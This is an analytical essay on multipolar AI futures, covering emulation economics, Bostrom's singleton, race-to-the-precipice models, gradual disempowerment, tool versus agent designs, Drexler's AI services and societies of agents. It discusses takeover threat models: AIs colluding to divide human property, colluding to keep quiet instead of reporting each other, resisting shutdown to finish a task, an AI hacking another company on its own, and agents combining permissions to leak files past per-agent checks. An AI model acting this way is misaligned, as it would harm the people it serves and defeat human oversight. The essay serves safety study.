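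Altman reassures readers that exponential progress always seems vertical when we look ahead and flat when we look back. That is true, but people do not speed up as progress does. If each doubling also takes less time than the last, as in Christiano's example, legislators fall further behind with each one.

Business leaders have since begun to describe the singularity as already happening. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) covers remarks Altman made in July, days after his company's technology hacked another company on its own. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by November, Silicon Valley's leaders were saying AI was driving change faster than humans could keep up with.

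These leaders sell AI and gain from the impression that it is unstoppable. They have also changed the meaning of "singularity". One that arrives bit by bit, while people go on adapting, is much closer to what More called a Surge than to what Vinge predicted. Without a stated threshold, almost any rapid progress would fit their claim.

### What the economy shows so far

Vinge's two signs are a better test. The first, an end to the shortage of researchers, has appeared only in part. AI agents now do some of the research at AI companies, but people still have to check their work and do the longer tasks. The second, lasting unemployment, is harder to judge, because workers who lose their jobs to AI may find others in different sectors, and it will take years of data to tell whether they do.

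The friction More describes can also hide large gains in one kind of work. If coding is a third of the work behind a software release, even instant coding raises the number of releases by only 50% until AI also takes over design, testing and reviewing.

AI companies' own sales could likewise grow quickly for years without showing in world output, which is more than $100 trillion a year. An industry with annual sales of $100 billion would account for less than 0.1 percent of it. Revenue understates what customers gain, but even a gain of ten times that revenue, built up over several years, would hardly show in the growth rate of the world economy.

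So far, the gradual view has been right about the approach to human-level AI. Useful systems came years before any superintelligence, several companies improved them at a similar pace, and investment grew as their value became clear. Yudkowsky had thought this possible but did not expect it. His forecast of ordinary economic growth has also held, but it would also have held so far if the economy were heading toward Christiano's four-year doubling.

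The predicted four-year doubling of output remains untested, and growth would have to rise about sixfold to produce it. In 2022 Christiano gave a 25 percent chance to a much weaker outcome, four consecutive years of growth above 10 percent before 2045. Growth of 10 percent a year would raise output by 46 percent over four years. Nobody has yet observed whether progress stays smooth once AI does most of the work of improving AI. If it does not, output figures might not show this in advance, because a company that keeps its best system for its own research has no sales of it for statisticians to count.

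## Many competing machine minds

A gradual takeoff makes it more likely that several companies or countries will build very capable systems at about the same time. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) distinguishes "monotheism", in which one AI controls everything, from "polytheism", in which many AIs stay in a fairly stable balance. Under polytheism, no single faulty system would decide everything, but competition has its own dangers. Hanson, who has studied such a world since 1994, expects most of its inhabitants to work for subsistence wages.

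### Workers that can copy themselves

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) supposes that human-level AI would be too hard to design from scratch. Scientists might instead learn to model small parts of the brain, such as single cells, then scan a whole brain and run the complete model on a computer. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new kind of machine, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works. He called such a model an upload, and later an emulation, or em.

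Emulations need no childhood or schooling, so their population can grow as fast as factories build computers. Hanson's example is an emulated contract lawyer who is indifferent to having copies of herself. She agrees to a copy if its life would be worth living, and the copy borrows the price of its hardware and repays the loan from its wages. If even a few lawyers reason like this and nobody stops them, they will keep copying themselves until wages fall to the lowest level that any of them will accept.

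Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose that 1,000 lawyers each earn $100,000 a year, and that a copy will work for $10,000, enough to pay for its hardware, its loan and a modest virtual life. Suppose also that the wage halves whenever the number of lawyers quadruples.

| Lawyers | Wage each | Total wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $100 million |
| 4,000 | $50,000 | $200 million |
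| 16,000 | $25,000 | $400 million |
| 100,000 | $10,000 | $1 billion |

A human lawyer would now also earn $10,000, which is not enough to live on in a rich country. Total wages have risen tenfold in this example, but only because clients buy many more contracts as the price falls. If they bought only a few more, total wages would fall. Even with the increase, much of the money goes to whoever supplied the computers and the loans.

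### First a help, then a replacement

Machines have so far mostly raised wages, but Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (drafted in 1998, revised in 2001) explains how they could begin to lower them. In his model the economy contains many kinds of job, and good work in one makes the others more valuable. Computers first take the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage. People keep the rest, and cheap computing makes their work more productive, so their wages rise. As computers get cheaper, they take more jobs until they do most of them, and a worker can then earn no more than it costs to run a machine that does the same job.

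Hanson uses the horse as a precedent. Carriages made horses more useful, but cars later replaced them. Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that the United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s.

The change could be quick. In one of Hanson's examples, machines go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in four years. Output per person more than doubles in that time, but the model's equations imply that human wages fall by about a quarter.

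Growth jumps as well. In the simplest version of the model,

growth rate = (a + αn + γd) / (1 − β − γ)

Here a is the growth of general technology, n is population growth, and d is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The exponents α, β and γ measure how much human labour, ordinary capital and computers contribute to output. Hanson set a at 1 percent, n at 1.5 percent, and α, β and γ at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02. He assumed computer prices halve every two years, which makes d about 35 percent. The economy then grows by 4.3 percent a year. Once machines can do all human work, labour's 0.25 moves from α to γ, and growth rises to 45 percent a year, so output doubles every 18 months.

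The top of the fraction becomes about five times as large, because falling computer prices now make labour cheaper too. The bottom roughly halves, because the economy can now add workers as fast as it can build them. Growth depends heavily on how fast computer prices fall. If they stopped falling, growth after the change would be 4.3 percent, the same as before. If they halved every four years, it would be about 25 percent.

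Hanson considered his estimate conservative because this version of his model assumes that technology improves no faster when the economy grows faster. In another version, people and machines learn by doing, and moving a single percentage point of output from human labour to machines makes steady growth impossible, so growth keeps accelerating. A model this sensitive to small changes is a poor guide to how fast the economy would grow. Hanson's paper also cites his forecast, based on past growth modes, that output would be doubling every year or two from around 2025, but output still takes more than twenty years to double.

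The economist Tyler Cowen expects machines to remain complements to human workers. *Superintelligence 17*, an online guide to Bostrom's chapter on multipolar outcomes, quotes his example of a doctor whose real work is to comfort and persuade patients. Hanson's model allows for such jobs. If customers will always pay for a human in work that contributes 0.05 of the original 0.25, output doubles every 27 months and human wages rise with it. It is hard to predict whether people would keep paying more for a human.

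### Who owns the machines

Falling wages need not make people poor if they keep a fixed share of all capital, because their income then grows with the economy. For example, a lawyer might earn $100,000 a year in wages and $10,000 from shares. If the wage disappears and the income from shares doubles every 18 months, the lawyer is back to $110,000 after a little over five years, while a lawyer without shares never recovers the lost income.

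Hanson therefore advised people to spread their savings widely, and perhaps to sell part of their future wages for shares in investment funds. He thought governments should tax emulations and pay those who lose out, because a ban would only move the technology to another country. *Superintelligence 17* mentions a proposal that governments give every citizen a portfolio of shares at the age of 18. All these plans depend on courts and governments continuing to protect human owners.

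Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the emulation economy in detail. Most emulations are copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people, crowded into a few hot, dense cities. A typical one runs about a thousand times as fast as a human, and the economy doubles every month or so. Many copies exist only to finish a short task, after which they end or retire to a slower speed. Humans live off their investments outside the cities. In the interview *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Andy Fitch notes that Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand. The economist Bryan Caplan granted the technology for the sake of argument, but complained in a review for Econlib (2016) that what Hanson derived from it "simply isn't very rigorous".

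Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and AI systems trained on text became useful first. The argument about wages still holds, because it requires only workers that are cheap to copy. But the income is distributed differently, since an emulation is a person who may keep some of what it earns, while everything an AI model earns goes to the company that owns it.

### What competition may strip away

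Bostrom accepted much of Hanson's economics but found the result far more alarming. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he considered how selection would affect minds that can copy themselves. People spend much of their lives on humour, music, play and conversation, and some of these habits may have evolved because they show off qualities that are hard to fake. An emulation could instead prove its abilities to an employer by letting an auditor inspect it, and one that never played would have more time to earn money to make copies of itself.

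Bostrom also imagined emulations replacing parts of their own minds with standard modules that do the same work more efficiently. If they replaced enough, there might be no one left who experiences anything. In *Superintelligence* he described such a society as full of technical marvels with no one to enjoy them, "a Disneyland without children".

Copying makes this kind of selection fast. A lineage that grows 1 percent more than its rivals in each round of copying outnumbers them about 21,000 to 1 after 1,000 rounds. That takes 25,000 years with human generations of 25 years, but emulations that copied themselves every week would need only about 19 years.

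Bostrom (2014) does not assume that the workers would suffer. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from the same chapter, he warns readers not to conclude that an emulation would hate working constantly and never seeing its family again just because they would.

Hanson had predicted much of this himself. He expected selection to remove "frills" that do not add to long-term productivity, and to favour minds that value life even when it is hard or short. He saw little wrong with this from the copies' point of view. He argued that an emulation that makes many poor copies shows that it prefers them to one rich self, just as parents accept a lower standard of living to have children. This is weak reassurance, because investors would search for the few people willing to live that way. The copies' consent would therefore reflect market selection, and people choosing whether to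 create such a world can reasonably give weight to what it would leave out.

### How many powers could become one

Bostrom thought that only a singleton could reliably control this kind of evolution. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) uses the word broadly, so that it covers a democratic world republic or even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. Any singleton could prevent arms races and a wasteful rush to colonise space, and could change which minds get to multiply. The main drawback is that if it goes bad, the whole of civilisation goes bad with it. A badly run country loses people and influence to better ones, but people living under a singleton would have no other society to flee to or learn from.

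Bostrom thought a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually. He pointed to the long growth of political units from bands of hunters to nation states and international institutions. That trend is weaker than he suggests, since the United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now. His better argument is that a singleton with good enough surveillance might last forever. If a singleton had a 1 percent chance of forming each year and could never dissolve, the chance that one existed would be 63 percent after a century and over 99.9 percent after a thousand years. This assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, but it would probably fall once people had spread through space.

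In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that an emulation economy would eventually invent AI better than emulations, and that the first group to have it might gain the decisive strategic advantage that nobody gained in the transition to emulations.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that emulations could form superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. For example, a company could save an emulation when it is rested and concentrating best, start a fresh copy from that state for every short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold. The copies would have to accept deletion, and he expected that some people would. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys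 the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere.

Frequent resets would also keep the copies loyal, because none would live long enough to change its values. A government could staff its entire army and police with copies of one tested mind. Shulman imagined a war between a superorganism and a society of ordinary individuals in which either side could destroy the other by sacrificing 90 percent of its own population. Individuals would hardly ever accept such losses, but a superorganism could treat them as routine and rebuild. He also saw a peaceful route to a singleton. Joint teams of copies from rival states could inspect every weapons laboratory, and resetting the teams would stop them from carrying secrets home.

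Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are harder to maintain than Shulman supposed. Copies that specialise in different jobs learn different things, and nobody may know how to merge the copies. If every copy comes from one central mind, the group loses the benefit of that learning. Hanson also thought contracts could secure most of the gains. A copy could agree before its creation to end when it can no longer pay for its hardware, without devotion to a larger whole. He pointed out that species and companies enforce loyalty well in small groups and poorly in large ones.

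Hanson is right that shared values do not guarantee coordination, but his examples come from creatures that cannot return to an earlier state. AI companies already work somewhat as Shulman described. They run huge numbers of copies of one model, and each copy starts a new task from the same trained state. The copies are not a superorganism, because they serve different users and share no purpose beyond what their training gave them. A fault in that training could still make them all fail in the same way.

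### Races to be first

A world of rivals may also be dangerous before any superintelligence exists. In 1998, Vinge sketched a race between two states that spy on each other with ever better technology. He thought the risks they take at the end of the race could lead to human extinction.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The higher μ is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners on safety. The teams also have a level of enmity e. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster, and when e is 0, the team does not mind who wins.

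Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's success. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, so it also adds ε/n to its risk of causing a disaster. The two effects balance at

s = μ / (e × n)

with a maximum of 1. More teams or more hostility therefore mean less safety. The results change if teams know more. The table gives the probability of disaster from the model's formulas, with e equal to 1.

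| What each team knows | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Knowledge of the teams' abilities raises the risk because a team that knows it is only slightly ahead has to cut corners to stay there. Extra teams usually raise the risk too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. Only weak teams then take risks, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak. Knowing everyone's ability can also be safer than knowing only one's own if hostility between teams is low and skill matters little.

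In this model, Vinge's spies would usually make matters worse. But the model doesn't account for rivals who want to agree on a slower pace and need information to check that the other side is keeping its word. Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy can make trust harder to build, so their result is a poor argument against letting regulators or treaty inspectors see what laboratories are doing. The model also assumes that every team knows how dangerous its choices are. A team that underestimates the danger would take fewer precautions than the formulas predict.

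### Whether rivals keep one another honest

David Brin hoped that rival AIs would keep one another in check. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, he wrote that science, justice, democracy and free markets all depend on people holding one another to account, which requires information to flow openly. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), he applied this to machines, proposing to give AI systems lasting identities and reward them for reporting one another's misconduct, since people may be too slow to catch it.

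Hanson relied more on property rights. In 1994 he asked why short people do not kill all the tall ones. He answered that they would have to worry about which group came next, and that some of their close friends are tall. Violence, he noted, is more common between separate groups, such as neighbouring nations or masters and slaves. He thought the safest course was to let emulations live, trade and borrow under the same institutions as everyone else, and he warned that treating them as property could provoke a revolt. He later extended his trust in shared law to robots.

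Yudkowsky replied in his debate with Hanson that the AIs could bargain among themselves and leave humans out. If AIs can inspect one another's code, they may be able to verify promises that humans would have to take on trust. They could then respect one another's property and divide up what humans own, without fearing that other AIs would later take their property too. European settlers in North America similarly enforced land titles among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there.

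Hanson could fairly answer that the settlers and the people they displaced lived in separate societies, the arrangement he warned against. That reply makes the protection depend on how much the machines need humans. A short person has tall customers, colleagues and relatives, but in an economy where machines do all the work, they would have few such ties to people.

Brin's proposal has a related weakness because it requires inspectors to be independent of those they inspect. Brin would reward AI systems for reporting misconduct, but systems that can bargain with each other might gain more by agreeing to keep quiet. Using inspectors from different companies would help, though models trained on similar text and rewards may still share weaknesses.

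### Losing control without a takeover

Humans could lose their influence even if every AI obeyed the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures have served human needs partly because they could not work without people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. Each time an institution replaces people with AI, it has less reason to consider what people want.

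No single system has to seek power for this to happen. A company that keeps humans in charge of its decisions may lose to one that does not, and a government may also give up human control to keep up with its rivals. Losses in one area also make losses in others harder to resist. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying against rules that would protect them, and AI-made media can help persuade voters that nothing is wrong.

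One objection is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments, so if their AI systems are loyal, they could order a change of course as soon as they noticed the problem. This objection is strong while people understand what their institutions are doing and can act together, but weaker if every owner who slows down loses money to those who do not. Ownership is also a legal claim that somebody has to enforce, so a shareholder who depends on AI managers, AI lawyers and an AI-run police force keeps the shares only as long as those systems enforce it.

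Hanson's comfortable retirees and the displaced people of *Gradual Disempowerment* live in much the same economy, but differ in whether its institutions still answer to them. The source of government revenue is one thing to watch. Some states that live on oil revenue have been able to ignore their citizens for decades, and a state that drew most of its income from a few AI companies could do the same.

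## Tools, services and networks in place of one agent

The rival AIs in a multipolar scenario are usually agents, systems that choose actions to achieve goals. Other writers asked whether advanced AI had to be an agent. They imagined intelligence growing in a market or a worldwide network, or being provided to people by tools and services that never act for themselves.

### Markets and global brains

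In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Alexander Chislenko described his ideal future as a "free-market Society of Mind". The phrase "Society of Mind" comes from Marvin Minsky, who had argued that a mind consists of many simple processes, none intelligent by itself. In Chislenko's version, many systems would pursue different goals and coordinate without coercion, with safeguards to keep them in balance. He expected fixed individuals to give way to small specialised units that would come together for one purpose, build whatever the next purpose required, and break up again.

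Chislenko feared that the world might instead get a "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg", after the collective in *Star Trek* that absorbs every individual it meets. To avoid this, he wanted research on systems of many agents, game theory, contract theory, secure communication and new ideas of personhood. His project, Hypereconomy, was a model in which independent agents trade information about what they value, while other agents coordinate them and decide who owns which knowledge.

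However, a society of parts can still act as a single agent toward outsiders, as the superhuman that Vinge imagined would. Safety depends more on whether some parts of a system can stop the others than on how many parts it has.

Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, defines the global brain in *Conceptions of a Global Brain* as the intelligent network formed by the planet's people and the technologies that connect them. He traces the idea back to thinkers such as the philosopher Herbert Spencer, who compared society to a living organism. In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, he argues that intelligence depends on a rich exchange with the world through senses and movement. In his view, a closed system could not become superhuman by improving itself, so superhuman intelligence could emerge only across a network of humans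 and machines.

Language models count against the first part of this argument, because they learned mathematics and programming mostly from text, without a body. But people wrote that text, so the models' abilities still came from the network. *From LLMs to the Global Brain* asks whether a global brain is already here. Heylighen's definition is too loose to settle the question, since the telegraph also connected people and their knowledge. The definition also leaves open whether one company could own the most capable part of the network.

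### A tool that only advises

Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, when donors asked it to assess the Singularity Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why he would not recommend the Institute. He thought a superintelligence built to be Friendly would still have a more than 90 percent chance of ending in disaster, even if 100 of the best-qualified people had checked the theory, because complex plans usually fail without feedback. He also thought the Institute had neglected a safer kind of AI.

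Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it, and the program isn't designed to trick anyone. Tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. A tool then displays that action and its likely consequences, whereas an agent carries it out. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so he expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default. Such a tool might even help solve the problem of Friendliness.

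Karnofsky answered several objections he had already heard. One was that self-improvement would produce an agent. He answered that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and come out as a better tool, and that if it needed more data, it could recommend collecting them. Another was that developers would build agents to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that developers in such a hurry would ignore Friendliness theory too, so the world would need security measures to stop them. This is a good argument against the Institute's programme, but in making it he accepts that competition may lead developers to choose agents over tools.

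Yudkowsky replied that the phrase "just make suggestions" doesn't specify a design. A planner can't examine every possible action, so its answer depends on both its goal and how it searches. Anyone can work out exactly what each move of a Rubik's cube does, yet researchers needed about thirty years to establish that 20 moves are enough to solve it from any position. A planner that is better than people at problems like this must be able to do original research and write its own programs. It would therefore have many of the abilities that make an agent dangerous before it displayed any suggestions.

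People may also be unable to check the advice. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only with a tree of billions of possible continuations, and a biologist might have to take it on faith that a proposed DNA sequence would cure cancer. Designers could reward the planner for making people's beliefs about its plan accurate, but that can also go wrong. One reader imagined asking for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The planner answers that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient commits suicide in despair, which makes the forecast accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

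*Tools versus agents* gives a simpler case, in which an AI asked to prevent human suffering proposes two plans. One is to kill everyone, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Anyone would reject the first plan, so human approval protects against openly terrible advice. It protects much less against a plan that looks like the second but has a fatal flaw nobody can find. Advice is still safer than action in one respect, because a tool cannot respond to people's resistance until someone asks it another question.

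### Why users want agents

Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software acts without human approval. A car adjusts its own fuel mix, and a trading program places orders within microseconds. In 2016 the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools as well as more useful, because a system that can act can also choose which data to gather and which calculations to run.

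As machines get faster, human approval takes up a larger share of the time needed for a task. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a machine needs ten seconds for each. Without human approval, it finishes in 17 minutes. If a person takes two minutes to approve every step, the task takes 3.6 hours. A machine ten times as fast would finish in under two minutes without approval, but would still need 3.4 hours with it.

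Turning a tool into an agent also takes little work. A programmer replaces the instruction that displays the best action with one that performs it, and has the program repeat the cycle. In 2023 hobbyists did roughly this with GPT-4 in a program called Auto-GPT, which prompted the model for a plan, carried out a step and gave the model the result. Auto-GPT often got stuck, but better models have since made the same approach useful.

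### Drexler's services

K. Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology pioneer who worked at Bostrom's institute, developed the fullest alternative to a single agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) begins with how people produce AI. Research and development consists of many tasks, such as designing networks, writing training algorithms, preparing tests and laying out chips, and none of them requires competence at everything. If AI can gradually take over all human tasks, it can take over these too, and each advance speeds up the next.

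Drexler accepted Good's intelligence explosion and saw no obvious limit to its pace. He rejected only the assumption that it requires a machine that rewrites itself. For example, one service could propose network designs, another could train them and a third could test the results. Engineers would use the best design to build new versions of all three services, then repeat the cycle. The technology would improve with each cycle, but each released version would stay fixed, so engineers could test it before using it.

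Drexler used "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client. In his model, general intelligence is the service of developing new services, and nobody needs one machine that can do everything. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), his slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, he called the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", meaning that he was forecasting this path and also recommending it.

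He thought the usual picture of superintelligence wrongly assumed that machines learn as humans do. A person learns while acting, and that experience stays with that person, but an AI system can act without learning. Its developers can pool the experience of many copies, train a new version and distribute it as a download. A very capable system therefore doesn't have to keep changing while people use it.

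Drexler's example of a safe service was translation. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but each job ends when the text is finished. Acquiring resources or resisting shutdown would only interfere with the work. Drexler supported this point with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which allows a very intelligent system to have a small, short task as its goal. The drives that Omohundro described arise mainly in systems whose goals have no such limits.

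Translation is an easy case, but some clients want things with no natural end, such as market share or military superiority. Drexler expected competition to push people to give machines control of tactical decisions, where speed matters. He thought strategic decisions were different because they allow more time, have higher stakes, and let people evaluate advice. This is plausible for a company considering a merger, but less so when a strategy depends on thousands of quick decisions, as in defending a computer network.

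The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler several times, and in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) he called the ideas important but doubted many of the conclusions. Another critic disputed Drexler's claim that self-directed agents would offer no compelling extra value. The critic argued that services might do all the productive work in an economy, but an owner who simply wants more money would still pay a great deal for an agent that earns it without supervision. The objection is strong because the owner gets the profit while other people bear much of the risk.

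Bounded services may also behave like an agent when combined. A company's sales and finance departments each have limited jobs, but the company as a whole can pursue profit for decades and fight off a takeover. If one AI service sets targets, another makes plans, a third carries them out and a fourth measures the results, together they pursue a goal that none has alone. Drexler wrote that the conditions for avoiding such behaviour needed further study. He also accepted that services could help people build dangerous agents, but expected a well-prepared world to have superintelligent security services that could contain them. Defenders would have to install those services before anyone released such an agent.

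### What companies built

AI companies now sell access to their models much as Drexler described. They release fixed versions, so a conversation with one user does not immediately change the model for everyone else, and they train the next version centrally. About four years after his report, Drexler judged that its abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated.

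The divergence weakens his argument for safety. He expected developers to build broad ability by combining many focused systems, but a single language model can now do many kinds of work. A separately sold service may be only a set of instructions and permissions around that model. Those instructions and permissions then restrict the service to its task, although the model itself can do far more.

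Companies also increasingly run their models as agents that work for hours, use other software and delegate parts of a job to copies of themselves. OpenAI's agents speed up AI research by doing many separate tasks that staff hand to them. This is Drexler's route to faster progress, except that agents do the tasks.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models still have no drive of their own. Living things must maintain themselves or die, so evolution gave them goals. A language model produces outputs for others, and its goals come from its users' prompts. This is a good reason to doubt that an idle model has a drive to dominate anyone. The argument is less reassuring for an agent with a year-long assignment, because Omohundro's drives could apply to it until the job is finished, no matter who assigned it.

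Heylighen also argues that no computer could calculate a complete measure of value for the real world, because the possible combinations of events multiply too fast. He concludes that the standard argument for dangerous drives fails. But an agent does not need a complete calculation to work out that it cannot finish a task after someone switches it off, just as people know that money helps with most plans even though they can't calculate everything.

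### Societies of agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) have revived Drexler's idea as a warning. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, they suggest that general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of them general. In their example, one agent has to write a financial report that no agent in the group could produce alone. It asks a second to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, and then combines the results.

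Tomašev and colleagues expect such groups of agents to form because the best model costs too much for most tasks, and because shared protocols let agents find and use one another. A better way of dividing work among the agents could then suddenly make the whole network more capable, without any new model. Developers might miss this if they tested models only one at a time. The researchers therefore want developers to track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and to look for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

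The argument relies partly on the limits of single models in late 2025, when most could not reliably complete software tasks that take a person three hours. Stronger models have since reduced those limits, so a company can often use many copies of one good model where it would once have needed a mix of different ones. The argument from cost still applies, since cheap specialized models remain attractive for routine work.

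Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that the vision of a single self-improving mind is "almost certainly wrong" in its most fundamental assumption, because earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living and thinking together. Language let people build on one another's knowledge, and writing let institutions manage what no member understood. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy.

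They find the same pattern inside reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which simulate several perspectives that question and correct one another. They call this a "society of thought". Developers had not trained the models to do this, but the behaviour increased when training rewarded only correct answers, and the models' accuracy on hard problems depended partly on it. This is good evidence that argument improves reasoning, but poor evidence that power will be spread among many minds, because the whole debate takes place inside one model that one company can own. Human groups also had to cooperate partly because nobody can copy or enlarge a brain, whereas developers can copy and enlarge AI models.

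Evans and colleagues see early signs of a larger society in OpenClaw, open-source software for agents that run continuously on a computer, and in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Such sites are hard to interpret. *Autoreflection* (2026) calls Moltbook a "uniquely messy corpus" and notes that the apparent participants in a discussion on a similar site might be one agent, its subagents or people pretending to be agents.

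They propose giving AI systems institutions as well as good training. A court works because the judge, lawyers and jury have defined roles, whoever fills them. Similarly, a labour department's AI could check a company's hiring system for discrimination, and a court's AI could check the government's own systems. This is close to the balance and safeguards that Chislenko wanted.

Institutions of this kind have to examine the connections between agents. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) points out that verifying each agent does not ensure that the whole system is safe. Suppose one agent is allowed to read private files but not to send messages outside the company, and another is allowed to send messages outside but not to read the files. Each passes its own safety test, but together they can leak the files if the first can message the second.

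Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: rules for the market in which agents trade, safeguards on each agent, monitoring, and regulation. They would also separate the market from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure, and have people check outputs before they affect the real world. Human checks bring back the delays that lead users to prefer agents. The layers also help much less if they share weaknesses. If each layer misses one dangerous action in ten, one in 10,000 gets through all four when the failures are independent, but one in ten gets through when all four miss the same actions.
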